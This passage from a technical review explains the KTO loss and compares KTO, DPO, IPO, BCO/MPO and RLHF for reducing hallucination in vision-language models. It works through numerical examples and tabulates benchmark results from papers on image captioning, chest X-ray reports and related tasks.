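With $\lambda_D$ as the weight for good (desirable) answers and $\lambda_U$ as the weight for bad (undesirable) ones, the loss for one answer is

$$\ell_{\text{KTO}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y) - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - h(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

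Training minimises the average over all labelled answers. It does so by moving the log-ratios of good answers above $z_0$ and those of bad answers below it. With $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 1$ and both weights at 1, the beach captions give:

| Caption | Label | Log-ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog runs along a beach" | good | +2 | $1 - \sigma(0.1) = 0.475$ |
| "A dog and a child run along a beach" | bad | −3 | $1 - \sigma(0.4) = 0.401$ |

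Both losses start at 0.5 because the log-ratios and $z_0$ are all initially zero. The good caption now has the higher loss because its log-ratio is only 1 above the reference point, while the bad caption's is 4 below. Neither loss depends on the other caption, so the captions could describe different photographs.

This independence partly addresses a weakness of DPO, which favours a policy with log-ratios of −4 and −20 over this one because the margin between them is wider. If $z_0$ stays at 1, KTO's loss on the true caption rises to 0.622 under that policy. The sum of the two losses still falls, from 0.876 to 0.731, so KTO does not rule the policy out. But its next update would push the true caption up more than twice as hard as the false one down, whereas DPO would push equally on both.

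### Estimating the reference point

In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Measuring it would mean sampling new answers throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead take the answers already in a small batch and shift them by one place, so that each input gets the answer to the next one. With $m$ examples in the batch, the estimate is

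$$\hat{z}_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1$$

Suppose a batch has photographs of a beach, a kitchen and a street. The beach photograph gets the kitchen caption, the kitchen gets the street caption and the street gets the beach caption. If the log-ratios of these mismatched captions are 2.5, 1.5 and −1, their average is 1, which is the $z_0$ in the example. Mismatched answers give more typical log-ratios than matched ones, which people or models often picked because they were especially good or bad. The estimate is biased and requires an extra pass through the model.

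To lower the loss, the policy has to make the good answer more probable without making answers in general more probable, which would raise the reference point $z_0$. If training raises the true caption's log-ratio from 2 to 4 but also raises $z_0$ from 1 to 3, the loss stays at 0.475. Removing $z_0$ lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 49.5%.

The estimate may work differently on images. A mismatched caption is nearly always wrong for the photograph, so a policy that learns to use the image should make such captions less likely. Their average log-ratio would then be negative, so the formula would set $z_0$ to zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO only on text, where they note that the estimate can also be too low.

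### Weights for unbalanced labels

Both weights are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion. When one label is more common, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that the total weight of the good examples is 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. For 9,000 good captions and 1,000 bad ones, with $\lambda_D$ at 1, that means a $\lambda_U$ between 6 and 9.

The KTO paper generally recommends giving more weight to rewarding good answers than to penalising bad ones, because this scored better on most of its benchmarks. It suggests the opposite for tasks where avoiding harm matters more, such as preventing toxic output. Reducing hallucination could be such a task, but a heavy penalty on false captions could also teach a model to describe less.

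### Why yes-or-no labels suit hallucination

An annotator can answer yes or no to whether a caption mentions something absent from the photograph, without comparing it to a second caption. *LLMOPT* (2024), a text-only system that writes code for optimisation problems, uses KTO against hallucination with labels of the same kind, as experts mark each training example true or false.

Training on pairs also wastes data. For example, Compagnoni and colleagues dropped every CHAIR-DPO pair whose captions tied. KTO could use those captions by labelling both good if neither contains invented objects, or both bad if they both do.

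But one label for a whole answer has the same weakness as a single reward in RLHF, because it penalises the true parts of a bad answer along with the false ones. KTO also lacks DPO's pairs, in which the effects on shared words cancel out. A false caption with no true counterpart therefore trains the model to avoid even "A dog", unless good captions elsewhere in the data offset this.

### The original tests

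Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on two families of text models, Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and Llama (7 to 30 billion). They split each preference pair into one good and one bad example. GPT-4 then judged the trained models' answers against those in the supervised training data.

After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without that stage, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference. The largest gap was on a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral. After one pass through AI-ranked answers, it solved 53.5% of GSM8K problems with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 58.6% with KTO and 58.2% with DPO.

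Ethayarajh and colleagues ran two further tests to check whether KTO was benefiting from the pairs. In the first, they discarded 90% of the good examples and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still got better results than DPO on Llama 7B. In the second, they kept only one answer per question, which removed 72% of the data. Mistral 7B trained with KTO on the remaining data won 63% of its comparisons, against 60% with DPO on the full data. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the second test shows only that KTO did about as well as DPO with less data.

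The first test left one good example for every ten bad ones. A recent vision-language model would often produce many accurate captions and only a few false ones, so the result is only indirect evidence for that case.

### Noisy labels, and when to prefer DPO

KTO's loss flattens in both directions, so its gradient is small on examples that the policy has moved far the wrong way. With $\beta = 0.1$, a good answer whose log-ratio is 50 below $z_0$ gets less than 3% of the maximum gradient weight, while DPO gives a pair with a margin of −50 almost its maximum weight. If an annotator has wrongly marked a true caption as bad and the rest of the data keeps making that caption more likely, the wrong label gradually loses its effect under KTO. The drawback is that a correct label that is hard to learn can lose its effect too.

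DPO and KTO also handle disagreement between annotators differently. Suppose six out of ten annotators prefer the true beach caption. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's best policy multiplies the odds of that caption by about 58, so if the reference model favoured the false caption by more than 58 to 1, the DPO policy would still favour it. KTO with equal weights keeps pushing the policy towards the majority's choice, with a fifth of the force it would have if all ten agreed. Following the majority is sensible for factual questions, such as whether a child is in the photograph, but less so for matters of taste.

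Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback is already a yes or no, especially if one label is much more common than the other. When the data consists of pairs with little noise and few contradictions, they expect DPO to work better because KTO may underfit. A smaller $\beta$ and more passes through the data reduce that risk. By this standard, DPO suits pairs made by adding errors to correct captions, while KTO suits verdicts from hurried annotators or an imperfect checking model.

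### Sentence-level labels and other text-only precedents

*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) applies KTO to single sentences as well as whole answers. The system breaks an answer into separate claims and uses GPT-3.5 to check each one against Wikipedia. A sentence counts as good only if Wikipedia supports all its claims. The loss treats each sentence as a separate answer, given the question and the sentences before it. Doing this with DPO would require a matching alternative for every sentence.

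Over three rounds of training, each with newly sampled answers, the share of supported claims rose from 71.9% to 78.5% for LLaMA3-8B. For Gemma-2B, a smaller model, it rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, while the number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135. As a result, unsupported claims per answer rose from roughly 15 to 28. In a one-round test on Gemma-2B, removing the sentence-level loss lowered the share of supported claims from 78.4% to 73.3%, which suggests that the finer labels help. Huang and Chen report that this loss sometimes made training unstable.

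*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) did something similar with images before KTO existed. Its dataset has labels marking stretches of a description as good, bad or neutral, without any pairs. The researchers trained InstructBLIP with an adapted DPO loss that raises the probability of the good stretches, lowers that of the bad ones and ignores the neutral ones.

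*Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynamicKTO, a text-only variant of KTO that sets $\beta$ by the type of question: 0.1 for whether a place exists, 0.3 for relations between places and 0.5 for attributes such as a road's length. With DynamicKTO, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about places rose from 35.1% to 48.6%, compared with 37.5% for the best version of plain KTO. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2% to 63.8%. The choice of $\beta$ may not explain the whole gain, because DynamicKTO also beat plain KTO by 57.2% to 43.3% on questions about whether places exist, where both used a $\beta$ of 0.1.

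In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used data that was unpaired from the start. They labelled a model's reasoning good if it turned a wrong answer into a right one and bad if it did the reverse, which gave 4,830 good examples and 2,143 bad. On a set of factual questions, plain KTO barely changed accuracy, which rose from 34.1% to 35.5% for Qwen3-8B and fell from 29.9% to 29.2% for Qwen3-4B. Giving more weight to reasoning steps typical of the good or bad examples raised accuracy to 37.3% and 31.0%.

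### A thin record on images

There is little published evidence on how KTO affects multimodal hallucination. Ethayarajh and colleagues left images to future work, and the clearest example since then concerns chest X-rays. Evidence for ordinary photographs, video and audio is even scarcer.

Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, trained CheXagent, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They sampled four reports for each of 80,000 examples and scored them against the report that a radiologist had written. The best-scoring report became the good example and the worst-scoring one the bad example. They ran KTO with two different scores:

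| CheXagent | GREEN (0–1) | CheXbert average (0–100) | Six other X-ray tasks, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before KTO | 0.249 | 47.9 | 76.0% |
| KTO, labels from GREEN | 0.328 | 51.7 | 75.6% |
| KTO, labels from BERTScore | 0.304 | 54.6 | 76.2% |

GREEN uses a language model to compare a report with the radiologist's, and BERTScore is a general measure of text similarity. CheXbert measures agreement on up to 14 labels, such as fractures and fluid around the lungs. It is the fairest test here because neither version of KTO trained on it.

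The gain in overall accuracy is substantial and came without harm to the model's other abilities. But a report loses marks for missing a fracture as well as for inventing one, so these scores do not show how much hallucination fell. Hein and colleagues also built their labels from the best and worst of four reports, as they did for DPO and IPO, so the study did not test KTO on unpaired feedback.

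Labels taken from reference reports can also be wrong because the reports omit findings. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, compared existing reports with radiologists' fresh readings of the same X-rays. The reports had left out 14 of 32 enlarged hearts and 16 of 142 cases of fluid around the lungs. An answer that correctly mentions an enlarged heart can therefore be labelled "bad" as a hallucination. KTO tolerates some mislabelling, but these errors all push the model towards saying less. To address this, Kobayashi and colleagues modify DPO to treat an unmentioned finding as unknown instead of absent.

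### BCO and the three-part loss of MPO

Binary classifier optimisation (BCO), a close relative of KTO, has had a much larger test on images. It also scores each answer separately, treating $\beta\,h(y)$ as the output of a classifier that should tell good answers from bad. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, made BCO part of mixed preference optimisation (MPO), which they used to train InternVL2, a family of open vision-language models.

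They developed MPO after DPO alone had damaged the 8-billion-parameter model. It answered 16.4% of questions with gibberish or repetition from which they could extract no answer. They also saw the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers fall together. MPO adds two terms to DPO's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$$

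$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w) - \delta\big) - \log \sigma\big(\delta - \beta\,h(y_l)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = -\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

In the BCO term, the reference point $\delta$ is a moving average of past values of $\beta\,h(y)$. The last term is the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen answer, divided by its length in tokens.

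The two policies from the DPO example show what each term contributes. Assume that the reference model gives the true caption a probability of 10%, that the caption is six tokens long and that $\delta$ is the average of the two current values of $\beta\,h(y)$:

| Log-ratios (true, false) | DPO loss | BCO loss | Generation loss | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −3 | 0.474 | 1.152 | 0.050 | 0.660 |
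| −4, −20 | 0.184 | 0.742 | 1.050 | 1.346 |

The DPO and BCO losses are both lower for the second policy, which almost never produces the true caption. Only the generation loss is lower for the first. This matches the experimental results, where adding only the generation loss to DPO cut the share of unusable answers to 0.4%. Full MPO cut it to 0.3%.

### Wrong answers written without the image

Wang, Chen and colleagues built about 3 million preference pairs from the InternVL2 models' own answers. About 2.5 million came from questions with known answers, so the chosen response was correct and the rejected one was not. The other 750,000 came from open questions. For these, the researchers used a model's answer as the chosen response. To make the rejected one, they cut that answer in half and had the model finish it again without the image. If the first half is "A dog runs", the model might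 continue with "through a park with its owner", because that is a common continuation in text.

The method needs no checker, but it assumes only that the original ending is better than the blind one. If the original mentions an invented child, the generation loss still makes the model more likely to mention that child.

To test these negatives, the researchers took the prompts and chosen answers from RLAIF-V, a method that splits each answer into claims and checks them one by one. They trained InternVL2-8B several times, changing only the source of the rejected answers:

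| Source of the rejected answers | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 18.4% | 40.6% |
| POVID | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| STIC | 9.4% | 37.5% |
| SeVa | 9.1% | 39.6% |
| RLAIF-V | 7.3% | 32.3% |
| Second half written without the image | 7.6% | 31.3% |

The blind endings did as well as RLAIF-V's claim-by-claim checks, and generating a pair took 571 tokens instead of 993. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the other three sources did worse because they use corrupted images, which are unfamiliar to the model and lead to unnaturally poor answers. Where the answer is cut also matters. The Object HalBench rate was 9.3% when the model rewrote the last three quarters of each answer and 11.6% when it rewrote only the last quarter. Rewriting three quarters probably made the rejected answers too obviously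 bad, while rewriting one quarter probably left them too similar to the chosen ones.

### Hallucination results with the full dataset

Training on all 3 million pairs was meant mainly to improve reasoning, and its effect on hallucination was smaller. For InternVL2-8B, Wang, Chen and colleagues also tried DPO and BCO separately, each with the generation loss:

| Training of InternVL2-8B | POPE | MMHal-Bench rating (0–6) | MathVision accuracy |
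|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 3.3 | 20.4% |
| DPO and generation loss | 87.6 | 3.4 | 23.4% |
| BCO and generation loss | 88.5 | 3.5 | 18.8% |
| MPO | 88.1 | 3.5 | 25.7% |

BCO did at least as well as DPO on both hallucination tests, so judging answers one at a time did not hurt the results there. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, BCO did worse than no preference training. The differences in the hallucination scores are small, and the POPE gain depends on how the model answers. When the model answered directly, MPO left the score almost unchanged, at 87.0. When the model reasoned step by step first, MPO raised the score from 82.9 to 88.1, while supervised training on just the chosen answers reached 84.0. MPO therefore mostly reversed the drop in score that step-by-step reasoning had caused. The 76-billion-parameter model's MMHal-Bench rating rose from 3.8 to 4.2.

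### Ten objectives on a reasoning dataset

Before settling on this combination, Wang, Chen and colleagues compared ten objectives on M3CoT, a set of multiple-choice questions about images that require several steps of reasoning. BCO came first, with 78.4% of answers correct after step-by-step reasoning, followed by IPO at 73.1%, DPO at 72.7% and supervised fine-tuning at 68.5%. Adding the generation loss, which helps keep the chosen answers probable, raised DPO to 78.9% and left BCO unchanged, so DPO no longer trailed BCO. MPO scored 79.1%.

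All ten objectives used the same learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that rate for KTO but give $5 \times 10^{-7}$ as DPO's default for models of this size, so the setting may have disadvantaged plain DPO. The test also measured correct answers, not hallucination.

KTO was not among the ten, and it can't be assumed to do as well as BCO. BCO uses $-\log \sigma$, so it keeps making large updates on answers that the policy has badly wrong, whereas KTO makes smaller ones. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO a loss of that shape, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. Noise may explain the different results, since M3CoT's labels are fairly reliable because they are based on known answers, while the rankings in the KTO experiment came from an AI judge.

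## Does the choice of objective matter when data and model are the same?

The results reported so far come from different base models, training answers and tests, so they can't show how the four objectives rank. A fair comparison changes only the objective. Few studies of vision-language models have made one. In most of those studies, DPO, IPO and KTO perform similarly, and changes to the training data matter more.

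### DPO, IPO and SLiC on the same pairs

*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues at Apple, 2024) gives the most detailed comparison. It trains LLaVA 1.6-7B, a stronger successor to LLaVA-1.5, on POVID's 17,000 pairs, whose rejected answers contain errors that GPT-4V inserted. Besides DPO and IPO, it tests SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), which widens the margin only up to a threshold and, unlike IPO, does not narrow margins that are already larger.

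| LLaVA 1.6-7B | Original | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 86.40 | 88.09 | 87.62 | 88.28 |
| MMHal-Bench rating (0–6), judge sees the image | 2.75 | 3.07 | 3.11 | 3.15 |
| Present objects mentioned in captions | 68.1% | 73.5% | 69.8% | 74.3% |
| LLaVA-Bench | 80.9 | 78.6 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| MM-Vet (knowledge and visual reasoning) | 43.94 | 40.60 | 43.99 | 41.51 |

All three objectives improved both hallucination scores. The best and worst differ by 0.7 points on POPE and by 0.08 points on MMHal-Bench, where the gap amounts to about eight rating points in total over 96 answers.

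Gaps this small could easily be noise. For each objective, Amirloo and colleagues report the best result of a search over learning rates, batch sizes, epoch counts and values of $\beta$, not an average over repeated runs. Even the untrained model's scores vary within the paper. Its LLaVA-Bench score is 80.9 in most places and 79.0 in one, and its MMHal-Bench rating is either 2.75 or 2.71.

The objectives differ more in their effect on general ability. DPO lost more than three points on MM-Vet and IPO lost none, as one would expect if IPO's fixed target keeps the policy closer to the reference model. IPO also changed the number of objects mentioned the least. But training on less data had much the same effect. A model trained with DPO on only 5,000 of the POVID pairs scored 43.4 on MM-Vet, 81.9 on LLaVA-Bench and 88.2 on POPE, though its MMHal-Bench rating was lower, at 2.93. IPO's advantage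 on MM-Vet may therefore come from changing the model less, which a developer can also do by using DPO with less data.

### Changing the data instead

Amirloo and colleagues also kept DPO and changed the dataset, using 5,000 pairs from each of three sources:

| DPO on 5,000 pairs from | POPE | MMHal-Bench rating, judge sees the image | Present objects mentioned | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
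| VLFeedback (GPT-4V ranks answers from 12 models) | 86.3 | 3.00 | 68.0% | 83.1 | 43.2 |
| POVID (GPT-4V inserts errors) | 88.2 | 2.93 | 71.8% | 81.9 | 43.4 |
| RLHF-V (people correct errors) | 84.4 | 3.35 | 64.7% | 72.1 | 39.7 |

Changing the dataset moved the POPE score by 3.8 points and the MMHal-Bench rating by 0.42, both more than five times the effect of changing the objective. LLaVA-Bench scores varied by 11 points across datasets and by less than 4 across objectives. The two ranges were about equal only on MM-Vet.

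The datasets also rank in opposite orders on the two hallucination tests. RLHF-V gave the best MMHal-Bench rating and the worst POPE score, which was lower than the untrained model's. A developer who used only one of these tests would choose a different dataset depending on which test it was, whatever the objective.

These datasets differ in their images and questions as well as their answers. A narrower experiment kept VLFeedback's chosen answers but replaced the rejected ones with copies of the chosen answers in which GPT-4 had inserted plausible errors. The MMHal-Bench rating rose from 3.00 to 3.33, a gain about four times the gap between objectives, while MM-Vet fell from 43.2 to 38.0. Who wrote the chosen answers mattered much less. With the same kind of inserted errors, the rating was 3.02 when GPT-4V wrote them and 3.01 when the much weaker LLaVA-1.5-7B did.

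The researchers also produced rejected answers without GPT-4. Their method, bias-driven hallucination sampling (BDHS), cuts each sentence of the chosen answer at a random point and has the model finish it with about 99% of the image tokens hidden. For a picture of a parking meter, the model completed "The main subject of the image is" with "a fire hydrant". If the result is too similar in meaning to the original, the process repeats.

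On the 5,000 POVID examples, training with BDHS answers gave higher scores than training with GPT-4V's inserted errors on POPE (88.8 against 88.2) and LLaVA-Bench (86.3 against 81.9). It gave a lower rating on MMHal-Bench, 2.71, which was no better than before training. Generating new BDHS answers during training raised that rating to 2.99.

### A reward model that learned to spot editing

RLHF is harder to compare fairly because it has more parts. Amirloo and colleagues first trained reward models on the same public datasets, then checked how often each one preferred the right answer in pairs it had not seen:

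| LLaVA 1.6-7B reward model trained on | POVID pairs | RLHF-V pairs | VLFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 99% | 34% | 59% |
| POVID and RLHF-V | 97% | 68% | 63% |
| VLFeedback | 76% | 53% | 82% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the POVID model's 34% on RLHF-V means it systematically scored the wrong answer higher. A version based on LLaVA-1.5 did even worse, at 24%. The likely reason is that each pair contains an original answer and an edited version of it, and the edited version is the rejected answer in POVID, where GPT-4V made the edits, but the chosen answer in RLHF-V, where people made them. A reward model that has learned from POVID to detect editing will be nearly perfect on that dataset and mostly wrong on RLHF-V. The reverse test fits this explanation, as a LLaVA-1.5 reward model trained on RLHF-V was right on only 12% of POVID pairs.

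Without any reward training, LLaVA 1.6-7B was right on 82% of the RLHF-V pairs when asked which answer was better. Training on POVID replaced this reasonable judgement with a shortcut.

DPO improved the model when trained on the POVID preference pairs, but PPO with a reward model trained on the same pairs made the policy's answers collapse. One plausible reason is that the reward model had learned to detect GPT-4V's edits, which were absent from the policy's new answers, so its scores weren't useful. DPO can learn the same shortcut because its loss has the same form as the reward model's, but it never has to score new answers.

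Training was stable only with the VLFeedback reward model. The researchers used it on POVID's images and questions, with both PPO and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). RLOO needs no value model because it samples several answers and compares the reward of each with the average reward of the others.

| LLaVA 1.6-7B | POPE | MMHal-Bench rating, judge sees the image | Present objects mentioned | MM-Vet |
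|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.4 | 2.75 | 68.1% | 43.9 |
| DPO on POVID | 88.1 | 3.07 | 73.5% | 40.6 |
| PPO, VLFeedback reward | 87.5 | 3.09 | 67.2% | 40.5 |
| RLOO, VLFeedback reward | 87.2 | 2.72 | 64.6% | 42.3 |

PPO matched DPO on MMHal-Bench and came close on POPE, but it required a much more complex training setup. The comparison doesn't isolate the objective, because the two methods used preferences from different datasets. Training with DPO on all 80,000 VLFeedback pairs lowered the POPE score to 81.8 and raised the LLaVA-Bench score to nearly 91. PPO showed neither change when it used a reward learned from those same preferences but trained on POVID's questions. The images and questions used in training therefore seem to matter even when the preferences come from another dataset.

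The reinforcement learning runs may also understate what RLHF can do. Amirloo and colleagues found that policies with higher rewards did no better on the tests than policies kept closer to the reference model, which suggests that the reward was the weak point. None of these runs used rewards checked against the image, which later work relies on.

### The same loss with new answers

Another experiment kept the DPO loss but sampled answers from the policy during training. LLaVA 1.6-34B, a larger model, picked the better answer in each new pair. A mixed version used stored pairs half of the time and new pairs otherwise.

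| Images and questions from | Pairs | POPE | MMHal-Bench rating, judge sees the image | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | stored | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 40.6 |
| POVID | new | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 43.3 |
| POVID | mixed | 88.0 | 3.10 | 82.8 | 42.8 |
| RLHF-V | stored | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 37.2 |
| RLHF-V | new | 85.4 | 3.27 | 79.7 | 41.0 |
| RLHF-V | mixed | 85.6 | 3.16 | 78.5 | 41.1 |

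Training on new answers preserved general ability on both datasets, and on RLHF-V it did so without worsening results on either hallucination test. On POVID, it lost almost all of the gain on POPE. This makes sense because POVID's stored pairs contain the kind of errors POPE tests for, and the policy's own answers may contain few of them. The quality of the judge also mattered. When the 7B model judged its own answers to POVID's questions, its MMHal-Bench rating was 2.72, which was no improvement.

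### KTO joins the comparison on AMBER

*CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO, IPO and KTO on a hallucination test. The base model was MobileVLM-v2 1.7B, a small vision-language model for phones. Small models of this family wrote captions for each image, and CLIP scored how well each caption matched the image. Each preference pair had a high-scoring caption as the chosen answer and a lower-scoring one of similar length as the rejected answer. Another language model supplied some questions with right and wrong answers, bringing the total to 750,000 pairs.

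| MobileVLM-v2 1.7B | AMBER score | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4 | 64.2 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 85.3 | 63.8 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.3$ | 83.3 | 64.0 |
| IPO | 83.6 | 64.5 |
| KTO | 83.5 | 64.7 |
| SLiC | 83.2 | 64.0 |

In Ouali and colleagues' comparison, DPO scores highest, but only at one of the two $\beta$ values tested. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered its score by 2 points, putting it slightly below IPO and KTO. Those two have only one reported result each, so a similar search might have raised their scores too. The data again mattered more than the objective. When DPO was kept fixed and only the CLIP model that ranked the captions changed, the AMBER score ranged from 79.8 to 85.3, and the weakest ranker left the model worse than before training.

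The score also hides where the gain came from. It combines the percentage of mentioned objects that are absent (CHAIR) with the F1 score on yes/no questions:

$$\text{AMBER score} = \frac{(100 - \text{CHAIR}) + \text{F1}}{2}$$

After DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, F1 on yes/no questions rose from 66.5 to 74.9, which accounted for the whole improvement in the total score. The model's descriptions became slightly less accurate, as CHAIR rose from 3.8 to 4.2 and the share of descriptions with a hallucination rose from 8.9% to 10.8%. Ouali and colleagues report only the total score for IPO and KTO, so either could have produced better descriptions than DPO despite scoring lower overall.

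### KTO with a larger model as the reference

KTO has a clearer lead in *LLaVA-MoD* (Shu, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which trained a vision-language model of about 2 billion parameters to imitate one of 7 billion. The paper tried both KTO and DPO in the last stage, using preference data from RLAIF-V. On Object HalBench, 7.2% of object mentions were false with KTO and 10.5% with DPO. The two methods were nearly level on the other tests, with 87.0 for KTO and 86.8 for DPO on POPE, and 2.76 and 2.68 on MMHal-Bench.

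Unusually, the reference model was the larger teacher instead of a frozen copy of the small model, so the log-ratios do not start at zero. Suppose the small model gives the true beach caption a much lower probability than the teacher does, and its probability for the caption with the child is even further below the teacher's. The margin is then already positive, so DPO's gradient on the pair is weaker than it would be at the usual starting margin of zero. KTO scores each caption separately and can still treat the true one as too improbable.

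Shu and colleagues similarly suggest that labelling an answer good or bad gives the small model a better signal for surpassing its teacher than comparing two answers does. If so, the result is weak evidence about ordinary training, in which the policy and the reference model start out identical.

### Chest X-ray reports

Hein and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on a single vision-language model. They trained CheXagent with five objectives on the same sampled reports, then repeated the comparison with a second method of choosing the best and worst report. The table gives the average CheXbert score for agreement with the radiologist's report, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

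| Objective | Pairs chosen by GREEN | Pairs chosen by BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 (46.9–48.8) | 47.9 (46.9–48.8) |
| DPO | 51.4 (50.4–52.4) | 53.7 (52.8–54.6) |
| IPO | 49.3 (48.3–50.3) | 53.8 (52.9–54.6) |
| KTO | 51.7 (50.7–52.6) | 54.6 (53.7–55.5) |

KTO scored highest whether the preference pairs were chosen with GREEN or BERTScore, but its interval overlaps with DPO's in both cases. IPO was clearly behind with GREEN but matched DPO with BERTScore. Changing the source of the labels raised all three scores by 2.3 to 4.5 points. ORPO, which needs no reference model, scored 51.5 with GREEN and 53.1 with BERTScore. A version of DPO with a term that controls length scored 48.1 with GREEN and 53.0 with BERTScore.

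The intervals reflect only the choice of test examples. Hein and colleagues trained each model once, tried three settings each for DPO, IPO and KTO, and warn that a wider search could change the ranking. IPO's best setting was the largest $\tau$ they tried, so an even larger one might have done better.

Length separated the objectives much more than accuracy did. The reports that GREEN chose were only 7% longer on average than those it rejected, yet DPO turned this slight bias into reports two and a half times as long as before:

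| Objective, trained on GREEN's pairs | Words per report, settings with the best GREEN score | Words per report, settings with the best length-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 56 |
| DPO | 140 | 69 |
| IPO | 100 | 58 |
| KTO | 71 | 56 |

Most of the extra text was repetition. To account for this, the researchers divided the GREEN score of any overlong report by the ratio of its length to that of the radiologist's report, then used the adjusted scores to choose the settings. The accuracy figures above come from models selected this way.

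DPO exploited length most, which fits the theory, since it never stops widening the margin and can keep using any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers. This matters for image descriptions because longer answers have more room for invented details. But the evidence comes from a single run at each setting, and each objective's best setting also reflects how strongly its $\beta$ or $\tau$ restrained it.

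DPO, IPO and KTO all left CheXagent's other skills intact, so IPO did not show the advantage in general ability that it had in the Apple study. KTO was the slowest, taking 2.2 times as long as DPO for one pass through the data, partly because it splits each pair into two examples.

### Comparisons further from hallucination

*Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization* (Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues, 2024) applied DPO, IPO and KTO to CLIP to make it resist typographic attacks, in which someone writes "cat" across a photograph of a dog and CLIP labels the picture a cat. The correct label served as the chosen answer and the written word as the rejected one. Average accuracy on attacked images rose from 31.3% to 49.0% with DPO, 51.1% with IPO and 51.7% with KTO.

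The task resembles hallucination in that the model has to rely on the picture over misleading text. But CLIP picks from a fixed list of labels, so the comparison can't show whether an objective makes a model invent things in free text. Training also included a penalty for changing CLIP's behaviour on clean images, weighted at 1 for DPO and 0.01 for IPO and KTO. The two-point gap could come from that penalty, and all the runs used one random seed.

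*Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts* (Vo, Nguyen and Ha, 2026) compares RLHF (with PPO), DPO and KTO for training a small model to translate photographed pages in Hán-Nôm, a historical Vietnamese script, into modern Vietnamese. All three methods started from the same fine-tuned model, and the rejected answers were the correct translations with omissions, mistranslations or weaker wording.

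| Measure | Fine-tuned only | PPO | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 (overlap of four-word phrases with the reference) | 0.509 | 0.649 | 0.654 | 0.646 |
| Character error rate | not given | 11.3% | 10.6% | 10.8% |
| Generated words that appear in the reference | not given | 82.5% | 82.2% | 81.8% |

Preference training raised BLEU-4 by about 0.14, and the choice of objective changed it by less than 0.01. Vo and colleagues call the small margins trends and do not claim statistical significance. Each run lasted one epoch, and PPO's loss included an additional supervised term. The study did not test for hallucination. The closest measure is in the last row of the table. Invented content lowers that figure by adding words that are not in the reference, but a legitimate synonym lowers it too.

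*Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) compared DPO, IPO, KTO and two other objectives on one set of text dialogues. All five worked, and some beat DPO. Neither this study nor the comparison of ten objectives behind MPO measured multimodal hallucination.

### The four objectives side by side

The table describes DPO, IPO and KTO in their standard form, which trains on stored answers. Developers can also train with newly sampled answers, as in the Apple experiment with DPO.

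| | RLHF | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data needed** | Preference pairs for a reward model, or labels that a rule can check | Preference pairs | Preference pairs | Single answers marked good or bad |
| **Reward model** | Yes, unless a rule gives the reward | No | No | No |
| **Sampling during training** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Behaviour at large margins** | The KL penalty halts the widening once it cancels the difference in reward | Keeps widening the margin, with less and less force | Narrows the margin back to $1/(2\tau)$ | Has no margin; the push on each answer fades far from the reference point |
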